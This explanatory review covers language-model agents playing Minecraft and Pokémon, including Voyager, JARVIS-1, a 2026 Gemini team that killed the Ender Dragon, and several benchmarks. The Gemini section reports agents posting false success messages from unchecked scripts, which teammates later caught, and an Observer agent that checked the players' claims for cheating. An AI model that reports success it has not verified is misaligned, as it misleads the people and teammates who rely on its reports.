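Voyager found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the programs as when GPT-3.5 did. GPT-4 proposed the tasks and judged the results in both versions, so the difference is due to the code alone. This is the paper's clearest evidence of how much the model itself contributes, as opposed to the software around it. A later version of GPT-4 did about as well as the first. At the time, GPT-4 cost 15 times as much as GPT-3.5.

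Even GPT-4 sometimes proposed items that don't exist, such as a copper sword, or called functions that nobody had written. It also kept trying to burn cobblestone as fuel.

### What Mineflayer does for the agent

Voyager's programs control the game character through *Mineflayer*, PrismarineJS's JavaScript library for writing Minecraft bots. The library tracks the blocks and creatures around the bot, handles its movement, and can find any block in milliseconds. An add-on, *mineflayer pathfinder*, moves the bot to a given position using A*, a standard algorithm for finding short routes.

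Wang and colleagues wrote a set of simpler functions on top of these. GPT-4's programs consist largely of calls to them:

| Function | What it does |
|---|---|
| mineBlock | Finds blocks of a given type within 32 blocks, goes to them, digs them out and collects what drops |
| craftItem | Goes to a crafting table within 32 blocks and makes the item |
| smeltItem | Goes to a furnace, loads it, waits and takes out the result |
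| killMob | Attacks the nearest creature of a given type and collects what it drops |
| exploreUntil | Travels in one direction for up to a minute, checking every second for something the program wants |

To collect iron in Minecraft, a person has to recognise the ore's speckled texture, aim at it, hold down a button until the block breaks and walk over the piece that falls out. Voyager does this with a single line of code, but GPT-4 still has to supply the knowledge that it needs iron, that mining iron requires a stone pickaxe and that the ore is usually underground.

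The search function may also give Voyager information that a human player doesn't have. It selects blocks by type and distance without checking whether they are visible, so it can return ore behind solid rock. A search with a radius of 32 blocks covers about 137,000 blocks, while a player in a narrow tunnel sees only the walls. The extra information is privileged state, like the complete scene graph in some VirtualHome tests. Wang and colleagues restricted the search by telling GPT-4 to keep the distance at 32 and not to cheat.

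### Dying, waiting and building

Voyager's set-up also removes much of the danger. In the ordinary game, a player who dies drops everything they were carrying and may have to walk a long way to get it back. If Voyager's bot died, it reappeared near the closest ground with its inventory intact, so a careless program that made it fall into lava wasted little more than one iteration.

The game probably also paused until GPT-4 replied. *Fabric Mods Install*, a set-up guide from a related project, includes an extension that pauses the server until GPT-4 replies. Slow replies have been a serious problem for language models that control physical robots, but they don't matter in a paused game.

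MineDojo, which publishes Voyager's code, instructs users to create the world in Creative mode, which gives players unlimited materials, and at Peaceful difficulty, which keeps hostile creatures away. The experiment can't have used these settings throughout, because the agent's error messages show that it lacked materials, and it collected gunpowder and an ender pearl, which usually come from hostile creatures. The paper doesn't report the difficulty setting.

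When the researchers built Voyager, GPT-4's programming interface accepted only text. This had little effect on collecting items but made building harder, because the text did not describe the shape of what the agent had built. With a person's help, Voyager could build a house and a Nether portal (a frame that leads to another part of the game). The person either replaced the judge, by looking at the structure and describing what was wrong with it, or replaced the part that proposes tasks, by splitting the job into small steps. *VoyagerVision* (2025), a follow-up, investigates what other kinds of input, such as images, add to such a system.

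### Were the comparisons fair?

ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT were designed for text tasks, so Wang and colleagues had to adapt them to Minecraft, where they say no language-model agent worked out of the box. They gave all three agents the game's messages and the agent's state, and also gave Reflexion the judge. The agents were not deliberately weakened, but none had a way of choosing a series of suitable tasks. The random-task experiment suggests that this put them at a disadvantage when they were told to collect as many items as possible.

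The new-world test is fairer because every agent received a definite goal, and GPT-4 split that goal into subgoals for both AutoGPT and Voyager. AutoGPT still failed all 12 attempts. Unlike Voyager, it treated a subgoal as complete whenever its program ran without an error, so it could easily move on to making a compass before it had the iron.

The paper's summary says that Voyager outperformed the previous state of the art, meaning the three adapted agents. Voyager's developers did not test it against agents that played Minecraft from the screen with a mouse and keyboard, which also existed by early 2023. They said that Mineflayer's high-level commands would make the comparison unfair, and that they wanted to see how far GPT-4 could go as a learner without also solving vision and movement.

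Both reasons are good. A pixel-based agent that learns to chop down a tree does something Voyager never attempts, and Voyager would probably have won a comparison by a large margin for reasons that had little to do with GPT-4. Without that comparison, the results are strong evidence that GPT-4 could choose sensible tasks, write code for them and correct its mistakes, but they are no evidence that it could play Minecraft as a person does.

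A better comparison would keep Mineflayer and replace GPT-4 with human-written programs. *Odyssey* (2024) partly does this by testing a ready-made skill library, which obtained a diamond in 21.7% of attempts within five minutes and 92.5% within ten. With the right skills already in place, obtaining even a diamond is fairly routine. Voyager's achievement was to produce many of those skills itself, starting from a lower level.

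### DEPS, Ghost in the Minecraft and JARVIS-1

Three other Minecraft agents from 2023 divide the work differently. In each, a language model chooses the next subgoal, such as "mine iron ore", but the controllers range from hand-written scripts to neural networks that see only the screen:

| Agent | The model's output | The controller | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEPS | A list of subgoals | A trained network that reads the screen | A diamond in 0.59% of attempts, in 10 minutes |
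| Ghost in the Minecraft | Actions from a short list | Hand-written scripts | A diamond in 67.5% of attempts, in 10 minutes |
| Voyager | JavaScript programs | Mineflayer | A diamond tool in one run of three, in 160 iterations |
| JARVIS-1 | A list of subgoals | A trained network that reads the screen | A diamond pickaxe in 6.2% of attempts, in 20 minutes |

The last column doesn't rank the agents. The time limits differ, and a diamond pickaxe takes three diamonds instead of one.

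**DEPS.** Wang, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Describe, Explain, Plan and Select*, a different team from Voyager's, had a language model write a plan of subgoals. When the controller fails at one, software describes the situation in text, and the model explains what went wrong and writes a new plan. A small trained network then chooses among subgoals that could come next. It estimates how many steps each would take from the current position and favours the quickest:

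f(g | s, P) = exp(−μ(g, s)) / Σ exp(−μ(g′, s))

Here s is the current state, P is the plan, μ(g, s) is the estimated number of steps to reach subgoal g, and the sum runs over all subgoals g′ that the agent could attempt now. If the plan needs wood and meat in either order and a sheep is nearby, the network will usually send the agent for the meat first, before the sheep wanders off.

DEPS completed an average of 48.6% of attempts across 71 tasks, compared with 21.6% for Inner Monologue and 25.8% for Code as Policies with the same controller. Without the network that picks the nearest subgoal, DEPS completed 39.4%.

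The controller was the main limit on the harder tasks. The team also ran DEPS in a text-only version of Minecraft that keeps the recipes and mining rules but needs no controller. The success rate rose from 0.59% to 50% for diamonds and from 12.6% to 69.6% for a group of tasks involving iron. Clumsy movement doesn't explain all of this difference, because the text version also leaves out exploration and danger. Half of the diamond attempts still failed when the agent only had to plan.

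*Ghost in the Minecraft* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) combines GPT-3.5 with scripts. One part of the system splits a goal into a tree of smaller ones using recipes and pages from a Minecraft wiki. Another picks from nine kinds of action, such as exploring, approaching, mining and crafting, which the scripts carry out using A* and simulated laser measurements. The agent uses no colour images. Unlike Voyager's search function, the lasers cannot pass through rock, which Zhu and colleagues say was meant to avoid "X-ray cheating". However, they made blocks break much faster than normal.

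They tested what each part added, over 40 games per version, each lasting up to ten minutes:

| Version | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| No splitting of goals | 0% | 0% |
| Goals split into smaller ones | 2.5% | 0% |
| Adding feedback from the game | 20% | 5% |
| Adding the wiki and recipes | 57.5% | 35% |
| Adding a memory of plans that worked | 95% | 67.5% |

The wiki information includes the depth at which diamonds are most common, which explains much of the increase from 5% to 35%. The agent also obtained each of the 262 items in the main part of the game at least once when given no time limit. Success rates are low for rare items, such as 4% for an enchanting table and 10% for anything made of jungle wood, since the agent first has to find a jungle.

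In *JARVIS-1*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2023), from the same group as DEPS, argue against custom interfaces such as Voyager's. They required the agent to play as a human does, with the screen, a mouse and a keyboard, at 20 frames per second. The planner reads a text description of what is on the screen and looks up plans that worked in similar situations. The agent attempted more than 200 tasks, at least 30 times each. It did well on simple tasks, with an average success rate of 89% for wooden items, but succeeded only 9% of the time on tasks involving diamonds.

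With 60 minutes instead of 20, JARVIS-1's success rate for a diamond pickaxe rose from 6.2% to 12.5%. The rate for VPT, a network that OpenAI trained on videos of people playing, rose only from 2.5% to 3%. Pickaxes wear out during long stretches underground. JARVIS-1 plans again and makes a new one, while VPT tends to carry on with the wrong tool. The task is also hard for skilled people, who got a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes about 12% of the time.

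The JARVIS-1 paper reports that the controller was often the bottleneck on diamond tasks because it could not reliably carry out even short instructions. The results with different language models fit this. JARVIS-1 did nearly as well with ChatGPT as with GPT-4, whereas Voyager found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 rather than GPT-3.5 wrote its programs. In JARVIS-1, the model only names the next subgoal, which a weaker model can do with a memory of good plans. Voyager's model also has to write working code, so a better model makes a much larger difference.

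## Four Gemini agents finish Minecraft

Voyager made a diamond tool in one of three runs, and its only goal was to collect new items. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that a team of four agents, all running its Gemini 4 Argon model, had finished Minecraft by killing the Ender Dragon. The run took 27 hours and 14 minutes (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026, *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*). The agents controlled their characters through Mineflayer, as Voyager did, but nobody gave them a list of tasks, a skill library or a program that checked their work.

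### What killing the dragon takes

The dragon lives in the End, a separate part of the game that players enter through a portal in an underground ruin called a stronghold. The portal's frame holds twelve Eyes of Ender. Players make each eye from an ender pearl and blaze powder. Tall creatures called Endermen drop the pearls, and the powder comes from blazes, which guard fortresses in the Nether, a region of fire and lava with its own portal. In the End, ten crystals on stone pillars restore the dragon's health during the fight.

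*Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) tests agents on the same goal and divides it into 24 milestones. An agent needs only ten of them to mine a diamond, which was itself a hard target until recently. Dreamer, a system that learns by trial and error, needed about nine days of continuous play to find one. In Scientific American's report on Dreamer, the computer scientist Jeff Clune called killing the dragon an even bigger target for AI.

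### What the agents received

The agents played in a new, randomly generated world on Easy difficulty, where monsters do less damage than on Normal and hunger can't kill a player. The researchers turned off cheat commands. They gave the agents only one paragraph of instructions about the game, telling them to defeat the dragon by any means within the rules and leaving them to divide the work.

Each agent wrote a short JavaScript program, a Mineflayer bot ran it, and the agent read the text output, such as the character's position, health and inventory or an error message. Half of the programs finished within 33.5 seconds. The game kept running while the model worked. Each character had a program running only about 40% of the time, and the rest of the time the agent was reading results or writing its next program. Some of the team's deaths probably happened during these pauses.

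The agents also had the tools that Gemini uses for software work, including a code workspace, a command line, web search and a memory that was partly private and partly shared with the team. They talked to each other through the game's chat. Their general instructions, which are the same for any environment, were to check the result of each action, build reusable tools, write down lessons and report honestly.

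### Twenty-seven hours and 605 deaths

Here is how long the team took to reach the main stages:

| Stage | Time into the run |
|---|---|
| Portal to the Nether lit | 1 h 42 min |
| First Eyes of Ender | 10 h 43 min |
| Portal to the End lit | 13 h 17 min |
| First agent in the End | 13 h 33 min |
| Last of the ten crystals destroyed | 26 h 34 min |
| Dragon dead | 27 h 14 min |

The agents wrote 2,783 programs, 22% of which ended in an error. They made about 24,000 calls to the model, which would cost about $520 at Google's introductory prices and $1,040 at its standard ones.

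The team died 605 times, mostly to monsters, an average of one death per player every 11 minutes. The team could continue because a player who dies returns to the game and risks losing only their dropped items, which vanish after a few minutes. Whatever the team has built or destroyed stays that way. The server also restarted six times, each time from a save up to five minutes old.

People take a median of 45 hours to finish the game, according to HowLongToBeat figures cited by Faldor and colleagues. The four agents finished sooner, in about 27 hours, but their combined playing time was about 109 hours, more than twice the human median.

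### Finding the stronghold

An Eye of Ender flies towards the nearest stronghold when a player throws it. One throw gives a direction but no distance, while two throws from different places give two lines that cross near the stronghold. The agent playing as "janesick" did this with a program:

1. It threw an eye from a point P₁ and recorded the eye's position every 50 milliseconds, which gave a direction u₁.
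2. It moved, threw another eye from P₂ and got a second direction, u₂.
3. It solved P₁ + t₁u₁ = P₂ + t₂u₂ for the distances t₁ and t₂. Each point has two coordinates on the map, so this is two equations with two unknowns.

The first throw was from (17.5, −164.5) in the direction (0.324, −0.946). The lines crossed about 1,280 m along that direction, at (432, −1376), which was 43 m from the portal room at (463, −1406).

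Minecraft players already knew this method, but the agent still had to write code that measured the eye's flight accurately. At 1,280 m, an error of one degree moves the line about 22 m to the side. Mineflayer helped because it gives the eye's exact coordinates, which a person has to estimate from the screen.

The team then had to carry the eyes to the portal. The agent "auratian" drowned while carrying all twelve, 8 m from its teammate "bulicame". Auratian and janesick each told bulicame exactly where the eyes were and when they would disappear, and bulicame collected them with two and a half minutes left.

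### The dragon that kept healing

The agents reached the End halfway through the run and stayed there for the rest of it. The dragon killed them 69 times. Between attempts, they read the dragon's internal state from the game and wrote rules for one another, such as approaching only when it was perched. When the dragon got stuck, all four jumped into the void, because the dragon resets once no players are left in the End.

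About 21 hours into the run, auratian pointed out that the crystals kept restoring the dragon to full health. It also worked out that the team could destroy them without a pickaxe by stacking dirt beside each pillar, punching the crystal and digging back down by hand. The team destroyed all ten crystals over the next four hours and forty minutes, and the dragon died 39 minutes after the last one. Bulicame, which struck the final blow, had 2.5 of its 20 health points left.

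Players know well that the crystals heal the dragon, and Gemini almost certainly had this fact in its training data. The agents seem to have taken more than seven hours in the End to connect it with their problem. Reading text instead of watching a screen may have slowed them down, since a human player sees a beam running from the crystal to the dragon while it heals.

### False reports and corrections

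The agents' programs could post to the chat, so a program could announce a success without checking for it. One of auratian's programs did this, and auratian retracted the announcement two minutes later, explaining that "my previous chat was an unguarded script branch". The program would have posted the message whether or not the step had worked.

In another case, janesick burned to death in the Nether while carrying twelve blaze powder. One second later, janesick sent a message that it was coming back with the powder. The cause was probably similar: the program sent the message without checking that the character was alive. The agent gyldenia pointed out the contradiction within three minutes. Otherwise, the team could have planned around powder it no longer had.

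Such errors were fairly easy to catch because the agents, like Voyager, could check exact records instead of images, and the server also logs every death with its time. The agents' instructions asked them to verify results and be honest, so the corrections were not entirely spontaneous. Two cases don't show how many false reports went uncorrected.

A fifth Gemini agent, the Observer, did not play. It checked the players' claims against the records, looked for cheating and reported none. The server log is better evidence for the win, since the Observer ran the same model as the players. The log records the achievement that the game awards for killing the dragon, and none of the programs used a server command.

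### What replaced Voyager's parts

Voyager's developers had built separate components around GPT-4 for choosing tasks, storing programs and judging results. In the Gemini run, general tools and instructions did these jobs:

| | Voyager (2023) | Gemini team (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of task | A prompt asks GPT-4 for something new and not too hard | Agents plan from a single goal |
| Reuse of code | Software stores programs and retrieves similar ones | Agents keep their own helper functions and shared notes |
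| Check on success | A separate GPT-4 call judges each task | Agents check their own results and one another's |
| Functions such as mining a block | Researchers wrote them | Agents wrote them |
| Control of the character | Mineflayer and its path-finder | Mineflayer and its path-finder |
| Death | The character keeps its items | The character drops its items |

The interface to the game therefore stayed much the same, and Gemini still did not have to steer around a tree or aim at a block.

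The agents built their own version of something like Voyager's library. Nineteen minutes into the run, gyldenia warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting command, and a helper function with a fix appears in 655 of the 2,783 programs. More than half of the programs use a counter to stop code left running by an earlier program that timed out.

Gemini's instructions also tell agents to verify results, build tools and record lessons, which are the ideas behind Voyager's components. The run shows that a strong coding model can apply these ideas to Minecraft without anyone writing a Minecraft version, but it doesn't show that the ideas are unnecessary. This is consistent with SCOPER's harness helping GPT-6 Astra much less than it helped weaker models.

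It is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the model alone. The Gemini team had four players and wrote thousands of programs, while Voyager had one player and at most 160 rounds of programming.

### Was it the first?

Faldor and colleagues call the run, to their knowledge, the "first end-to-end autonomous completion of Minecraft by AI agents". They qualify this by saying that the agents used only the standard Mineflayer library, with no world chosen in advance and no game-specific tools that people had written. The qualification matters, because they cite two community projects that had already reported killing the dragon:

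- AI Bengineering had a single Claude Opus 5 agent play on Normal difficulty with 37 high-level Minecraft tools. The project dates its kill to September 15, 2026.
- R. Malde's project, which began later that month, combined a planner with a second model that selected actions. It played on Peaceful difficulty, in a fixed world that speedrunners use.

Malde's conditions were much easier. In a fixed world, a developer can know in advance where everything is, and Peaceful difficulty removes the ordinary monsters that caused most of the Gemini team's deaths. The Claude run is a more serious rival for the title than Malde's. It used one agent instead of four and faced stronger monsters, though its 37 tools handled some of the work that Gemini's agents had to program themselves.

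Language-model agents had therefore killed the dragon before Google's report. The Gemini run is the first known case in which agents did so starting in a random world, with no Minecraft-specific tools except a public library for controlling the character.

### One run, with sight through rock

Google's team reports only one run, the first it launched. A single success is consistent with almost any true success rate above a few percent. Other long games have gone less well. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* covers a 141-hour test in which Astra turned to farming potatoes after a monster called a Creeper blew it up.

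Mineflayer also gave the Gemini agents information that players don't normally see. They could find blocks behind solid rock, as Voyager's search function probably could too, and read the dragon's internal state, including the number of its current behaviour phase. This made it much easier to follow their rule of approaching the dragon only when it was perched.

Faldor and colleagues acknowledge this and say that playing from the screen with a keyboard and mouse, as Google's SIMA 2 does, remains much harder. *LiveCraft* (2026) tests that harder version. It gives agents built on the coding tools Claude Code and Codex only images and basic actions, and the game keeps running while they think. One of its two sets of tasks follows the route to the dragon. Easing the time pressure was not enough, and the study identifies seeing, low-level control and long-term memory as the bottlenecks. Mineflayer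 handles much of the seeing and low-level control for an agent.

### MineExplorer: removing what only a player would know

Faldor and colleagues point out that Gemini had extensive prior knowledge of Minecraft and Mineflayer. For example, the agents built shelters with two-block ceilings because Endermen are too tall to fit under them. They could also search the web. None of their programs made a network request, and neither their chat nor the Observer's report mentions a web source, but a search outside the game might not appear in any of these records.

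Testing models on tasks that don't need such knowledge is one way to find out how much it matters. For *MINEEXPLORER*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 compare each of 3,382 simple Minecraft tasks with a summary of the game's rules. They removed tasks that depended on rules an ordinary person wouldn't expect, such as unusual crafting recipes, which left 1,497 tasks (44%).

Ju and colleagues then had a group of AI agents combine these into chains of one to four tasks, each with its own scene and automatic checks. The instruction doesn't list the earlier tasks in a chain. For example, an agent told to mine a block might have to work out that it needs to prepare a tool first. People rejected about a fifth of the results, leaving 813.

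The models played from images, with up to 20 recent frames as memory, for three minutes of game time. These are the success rates for five of the 18 models:

| Model | One task | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.7% | 32.7% | 20.7% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.2% | 28.7% | 15.2% | 8.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.6% | 20.1% | 13.8% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4% | 10.2% | 8.3% | 2.6% |
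| Qwen3-VL-235B | 27.3% | 3.9% | 3.5% | 0.0% |

Opus 4.6 completes 77.7% of the single tasks, so it would complete 60% of the two-task chains if the tasks in a chain were independent and as easy as the single ones. It completes 32.7%, equivalent to 57% per task, and its results on longer chains are equivalent to about 59% per task. Most of the drop in per-task success therefore appears as soon as the instruction leaves something out, and it doesn't grow much with further steps.

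Opus 4.6's most common error was failing to find its way to a target, which Mineflayer's search and path-finding would largely have handled. When it succeeded, it took an average of 73 of the 1,800 steps available, so lack of time was not the main problem.

Claude Opus 4.6 may have had an advantage because it also selected the tasks and helped build the scenes, and people approved them while watching recordings of it playing. Ju and colleagues argue that the automatic checks and human review limit this bias.

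These results show that models lack more than knowledge of Minecraft's odd rules, but they don't show how much Gemini's knowledge contributed to killing the dragon. The models tested are older than Gemini 4 Argon and had to play from images, so the two tests differ in much more than the knowledge they require.

### SciCrafter: discovering rules and then using them

*Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used a set-up closer to Gemini's. Each model worked from text instead of images and ran inside Claude Code, a general coding agent. The paper's benchmark, SciCrafter, tests agents on redstone, Minecraft's version of electrical wiring. The agent has to build a circuit that lights a number of lamps in a given pattern when someone presses a button.

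Many models know roughly how redstone works but not the details these tasks require. A signal starts at strength 15 and loses one for every block it travels. A repeater restores it, but works in only one direction and adds a delay. Basic wiring can light four lamps at once, but lighting 64 at once requires repeaters with balanced delays.

There are five kinds of task with five levels each. An agent starts at the easiest level, carries its experience forward and can test its circuits 50 times per task. Zhou and colleagues ran each model eight times, first alone and then with two kinds of help:

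| Model | Alone | With hints | With hints and a "scientist" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.0% | 52.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 51.0% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.0% | 46.0% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.5% | 37.5% | 46.5% |

The hints identify what to investigate, such as the direction a signal flows, without giving the answer. The "scientist" is a second agent that takes questions from the first, runs each controlled experiment three times and records its findings in a shared notebook.

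Hints doubled the success rate of the best models, which suggests that these models could often work out a rule once they knew which rule to look for. Zhou and colleagues caution that a hint may also help by reminding the agent to explore. The Gemini agents' long struggle with the dragon looks similar, because they had a workable plan once one of them asked why the dragon's health kept returning.

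Zhou and colleagues also report that the format of the notebook matters. Gemini 3 Pro scored 64.0% when each entry listed a claim, its evidence, its limits and an example, and 58.0% when the agent chose its own format. With 200 attempts per format, the six-point gap could be due to chance.

No model completed a level-five task, even with all the help. These tasks make up a fifth of the total, so Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 64% overall, completed 80% of the easier ones. Hints and experiments were enough for most of those, but the largest circuits also required careful planning in three dimensions. One 32-lamp circuit failed because the agent placed repeaters backwards, which cut off 24 lamps.

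SciCrafter doesn't fully separate discovery from memory either, because its redstone follows the normal rules, which the models have read about. Zhou and colleagues plan to randomise the rules so that a memorised fact could be wrong. A dragon run in a game with altered rules would test much better whether agents can learn an unfamiliar world, since Gemini's agents would have to discover for themselves what heals the dragon.

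## Pokémon and SIMA 2: playing from the screen

The Gemini agents that finished Minecraft read the game as text and left the walking and aiming to Mineflayer. An agent that plays from the screen receives images and sends button presses or mouse movements, as a human player does, so it has to recognise what is in front of it, work out where it is and judge how far to move.

Since early 2025, Claude, Gemini and GPT models have attempted Pokémon in roughly this way, though most had software that read part of the game for them. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, a version of Gemini trained on recorded gameplay, controls 3D games with a keyboard and mouse and gets no data from inside the game.

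### What a Pokémon player has to do

In Pokémon Red and Blue, two nearly identical Game Boy games, the player walks across a grid of square tiles, catches creatures and trains them to fight. The player has to earn badges from eight gym leaders and then win a final series of battles. The console has eight buttons, and the screen shows ten tiles by nine. To reach a door four tiles up and two to the right, behind a fence, a model playing from the screen has to recognise the door, count the tiles, notice the fence and press the right buttons.

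Control is fairly easy in one respect. The game mostly waits for the player and battles are turn-based, so a slow model loses only time. The game is hard because it is long and much of it depends on earlier steps. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a run in which Gemini needed the move Cut, which clears certain trees. It had to finish a quest on a ship to get the move, catch a Pokémon that could learn it, add that Pokémon to its team and teach it Cut.

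Models also read the screen badly. *Research Notes*, a write-up of runs with Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, describes model vision of Pokémon Red as "Really Bad." It puts the cost of getting through Mt. Moon, an early cave, at about $1,500 for 50,000 steps.

### What the harnesses supplied

David Hershey of Anthropic built Claude Plays Pokémon as a side project to see how Claude handled very long tasks. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* reports that after more than a month of live-streamed play, Claude had not finished Pokémon Red. *Claude Plays Pokemon*, a project description, lists three main aids in the harness: a grid of coordinates over the screenshot that helped Claude find walkable tiles, a navigation tool, and a knowledge base that Claude edited as its long-term memory.

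Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no connection to Google, built a more elaborate harness for Gemini 2.5 Pro:

- **Game state.** Software read facts from the Game Boy's memory and passed them to Gemini as text, along with a screenshot.
- **Map.** The harness stored every tile that Gemini had explored, with its coordinates, its type (such as water or grass) and a count of visits. It also marked exits to other areas. Unexplored tiles stayed hidden.
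- **Route-finding.** Gemini could ask a second copy of itself for a route. This copy had instructions to work through a path-finding algorithm in its reasoning, and it found some routes of up to 150 actions. Another copy solved puzzles that involve pushing boulders.
- **Notes.** Every 100 turns, a summary replaced the record of recent actions, and every 1,000 turns Gemini compressed the summaries. It also kept a list of goals.
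- **Criticism.** Every 25 turns, another copy of Gemini read the same material and pointed out mistakes.

On the project's page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), Zhang argues that the map isn't cheating, because people build mental maps as they play and models at the time couldn't. That is a fair reason to supply a map, but this one also gave Gemini the exact type of each tile, which a person has to recognise from the picture. The run therefore did not test whether Gemini could recognise tiles by sight.

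Gemini finished Blue twice. The first run began on March 28, 2025 and took 813 hours, during which Zhang kept changing the harness. Zhang also gave Gemini one specific hint, that it had to talk to a certain character twice to get a key. The second run used a fixed harness and took 406.5 hours, even though Gemini went through a difficult optional dungeon that it had skipped the first time. Google had updated the model between the runs, so the improvement doesn't come from the harness alone.

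Here are the main Pokémon runs up to late 2026:

| Model | Game | Result | Help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first run | Blue | Finished in 813 hours | Game state as text, map, route-finder; harness changed during the run |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, second run | Blue | Finished in 406.5 hours | The same kinds of help, with the harness fixed |
| GPT-5 | Red | Finished in 6,470 steps | Its own harness |
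| Claude, several models | Red | Finished after more than a year of attempts | Aids such as saved screenshots |
| Claude Fable 5 | FireRed | Finished | Screenshots only, in a minimal harness |
| Jev | Red | Finished in under a week | A list of choices, and coaching from Claude Opus 5 |

GPT-5's figure comes from Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026), in *The PokeAgent Challenge*. They also mention that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached Victory Road, the last cave before the final battles. *On getting unstuck* reports that Claude eventually won, and attributes this to gradual gains in memory and spatial reasoning and some help from tools. Downing (2026), in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red*, describes Jev, which only picks from options that software gives it and is not a language model.

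### Why the hours don't rank the models

In April 2025, *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokemon* compared a Gemini run of about 68,000 actions with a Claude run of about 215,000. It noted that Gemini had more detailed text labels and a text map, so the gap was weak evidence of which model was better. Zhang likewise asked viewers not to treat the two streams as "a serious competition".

Step counts have a similar problem. A model that chooses one button press per step needs 30 steps to walk 30 tiles, which takes ten minutes at 20 seconds a step. A model that can name a destination and let software press the buttons needs one step and perhaps 20 seconds. The second model looks 30 times better at walking, but only because software does the walking. Playing time in hours also depends on how quickly the model responds, and results from Red, Crystal and FireRed are hard to compare because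 they are different games.

Karten and colleagues wanted a test in which these things stay fixed. They chose the opening of Pokémon Emerald, up to the first gym leader, and divided it into 15 milestones. Agents get the picture and a few facts, such as the health of their Pokémon, but not the positions of obstacles. The game keeps running while they think. These are some of the times:

| Player | Time to beat the first gym leader |
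|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner | 18 minutes |
| Heatz, winner of the 2025 competition | 40 minutes |
| Average human player | 1 h 22 min |
| Best competition entry that relied on a language model to play | 1 h 29 min |
| Gemini 3 Flash in the organisers' harness, average | 2 h 24 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same harness | 6 h 25 min to 20 h 45 min |

The last two rows are a fair comparison of models, at least for this harness. Heatz used a language model to break the route into subgoals and write a script for each one, then trained small neural networks to copy the scripts and improve on them by trial and error. The networks didn't have to wait for a language model while playing, so they chose moves faster than the agent from a team called Deepest, which came fifth on time. But they took 1,608 steps, while Deepest took only 649. Which agent is better depends on whether time or the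 number of moves matters more.

### The same model with and without help

Zhang removed the screenshots from Gemini's input for part of a run, and Gemini played about as well without them. GPT-4o likewise did about as well without images on EB-ALFRED. The Pokémon runs are therefore good evidence that Gemini could plan from a text map, but weak evidence that it could interpret the screenshots.

Removing the whole harness had a much larger effect. Karten and colleagues report that the leading models of the time completed almost none of the Emerald route without a harness. They wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in conversations. The models also did poorly in ordinary coding harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex CLI, because they lost track of their progress. The same models could complete the route in the organisers' harness, which has a conventional path-finding program and separate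 helpers for battles and puzzles.

The model still matters when the harness stays the same. In Zhang's set-up, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed to find even simple routes. Zhang later raced Gemini 3 Pro against Gemini 2.5 Pro in Pokémon Crystal. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*, Gemini 3 Pro collected all 16 badges and beat the game's hidden final opponent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro collected four badges.

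### Searching for tea

In Red and Blue, a thirsty guard blocks a gate until the player brings a drink from a vending machine. In the remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen, the guard wants tea, an item that doesn't exist in the original games. Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing Blue, spent many hours looking for the tea or trying to hand it over. The mistake probably came from text about the remakes in its training data.

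The notes made such beliefs hard to correct, because Gemini reread any false statement in its goals and summaries on every turn. At one point it planned to walk into a house and out again in case that made a guard move. The copy of Gemini that was supposed to catch mistakes sometimes caused them. In Minecraft, the Gemini team could check a false report against the server's record of deaths, but Blue had no record that Gemini could use to find out that an item did not exist.

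For the second run, Zhang told Gemini to play as a newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game. It then avoided several of these mistakes, though the instruction may have kept it from using helpful knowledge.

Gemini can accept more than a million tokens, but when its record grew well beyond 100,000, it also tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans. When its Pokémon were low on health, it repeatedly wrote that it had to heal or escape, and sometimes stopped using the route-finder.

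Gemini could also solve problems it can't have read about, including one created by the harness's timing. On one sloping road, it got stuck on a tile that a person could leave by pressing buttons quickly, which the harness did not allow. After four hours of failed attempts, it escaped using Fly, a move that carries the player to a town.

### Fable 5 without a map

Anthropic's launch material for Claude Fable 5, in June 2026, included a time-lapse titled *Claude Fable 5 beats Pokémon FireRed only using vision*. Fable 5 played the whole game from screenshots, without maps, navigation aids or data from the game's memory. Earlier Claude models had struggled with FireRed even with such help. Three months before the launch, Karten and colleagues had written that a harness was necessary for any progress. Their test was harder in one way, since Emerald did not pause, but Fable 5 finished an entire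 game, while earlier models had not reached the first gym.

In *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased*, Hu accepts the result but argues that it depended on more than vision. In Hu's FireRed run, Fable 5 wrote down "Oak's Parcel", an item the player has to deliver early on, 141 turns before the game mentioned it. Hu estimates that memorised walkthroughs account for half of Fable 5's fluency. Gemini had gone looking for tea because it remembered the wrong game, whereas Fable 5 remembered the right one, which made its notes more reliable and the pictures less important.

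Hu then removed more of the help. In *Fable 5 Plays Pokemon Sapphire Vision-Only*, Fable 5 got a blank page for notes, with no rules for filling it and no advice on how many times to press a button. It played faster than it had in FireRed. The run covered 2,000 decisions in 7 hours and 11 minutes and cost $93.87, or about 13 seconds and five cents per decision. Fable 5 could recall this game's walkthrough too, so the run shows that it didn't need the advice, but not how well it would play an unfamiliar game. Hu tested that in *The Brave Wanderer*, using the same model and harness on a fan-made Pokémon game from January 2026.

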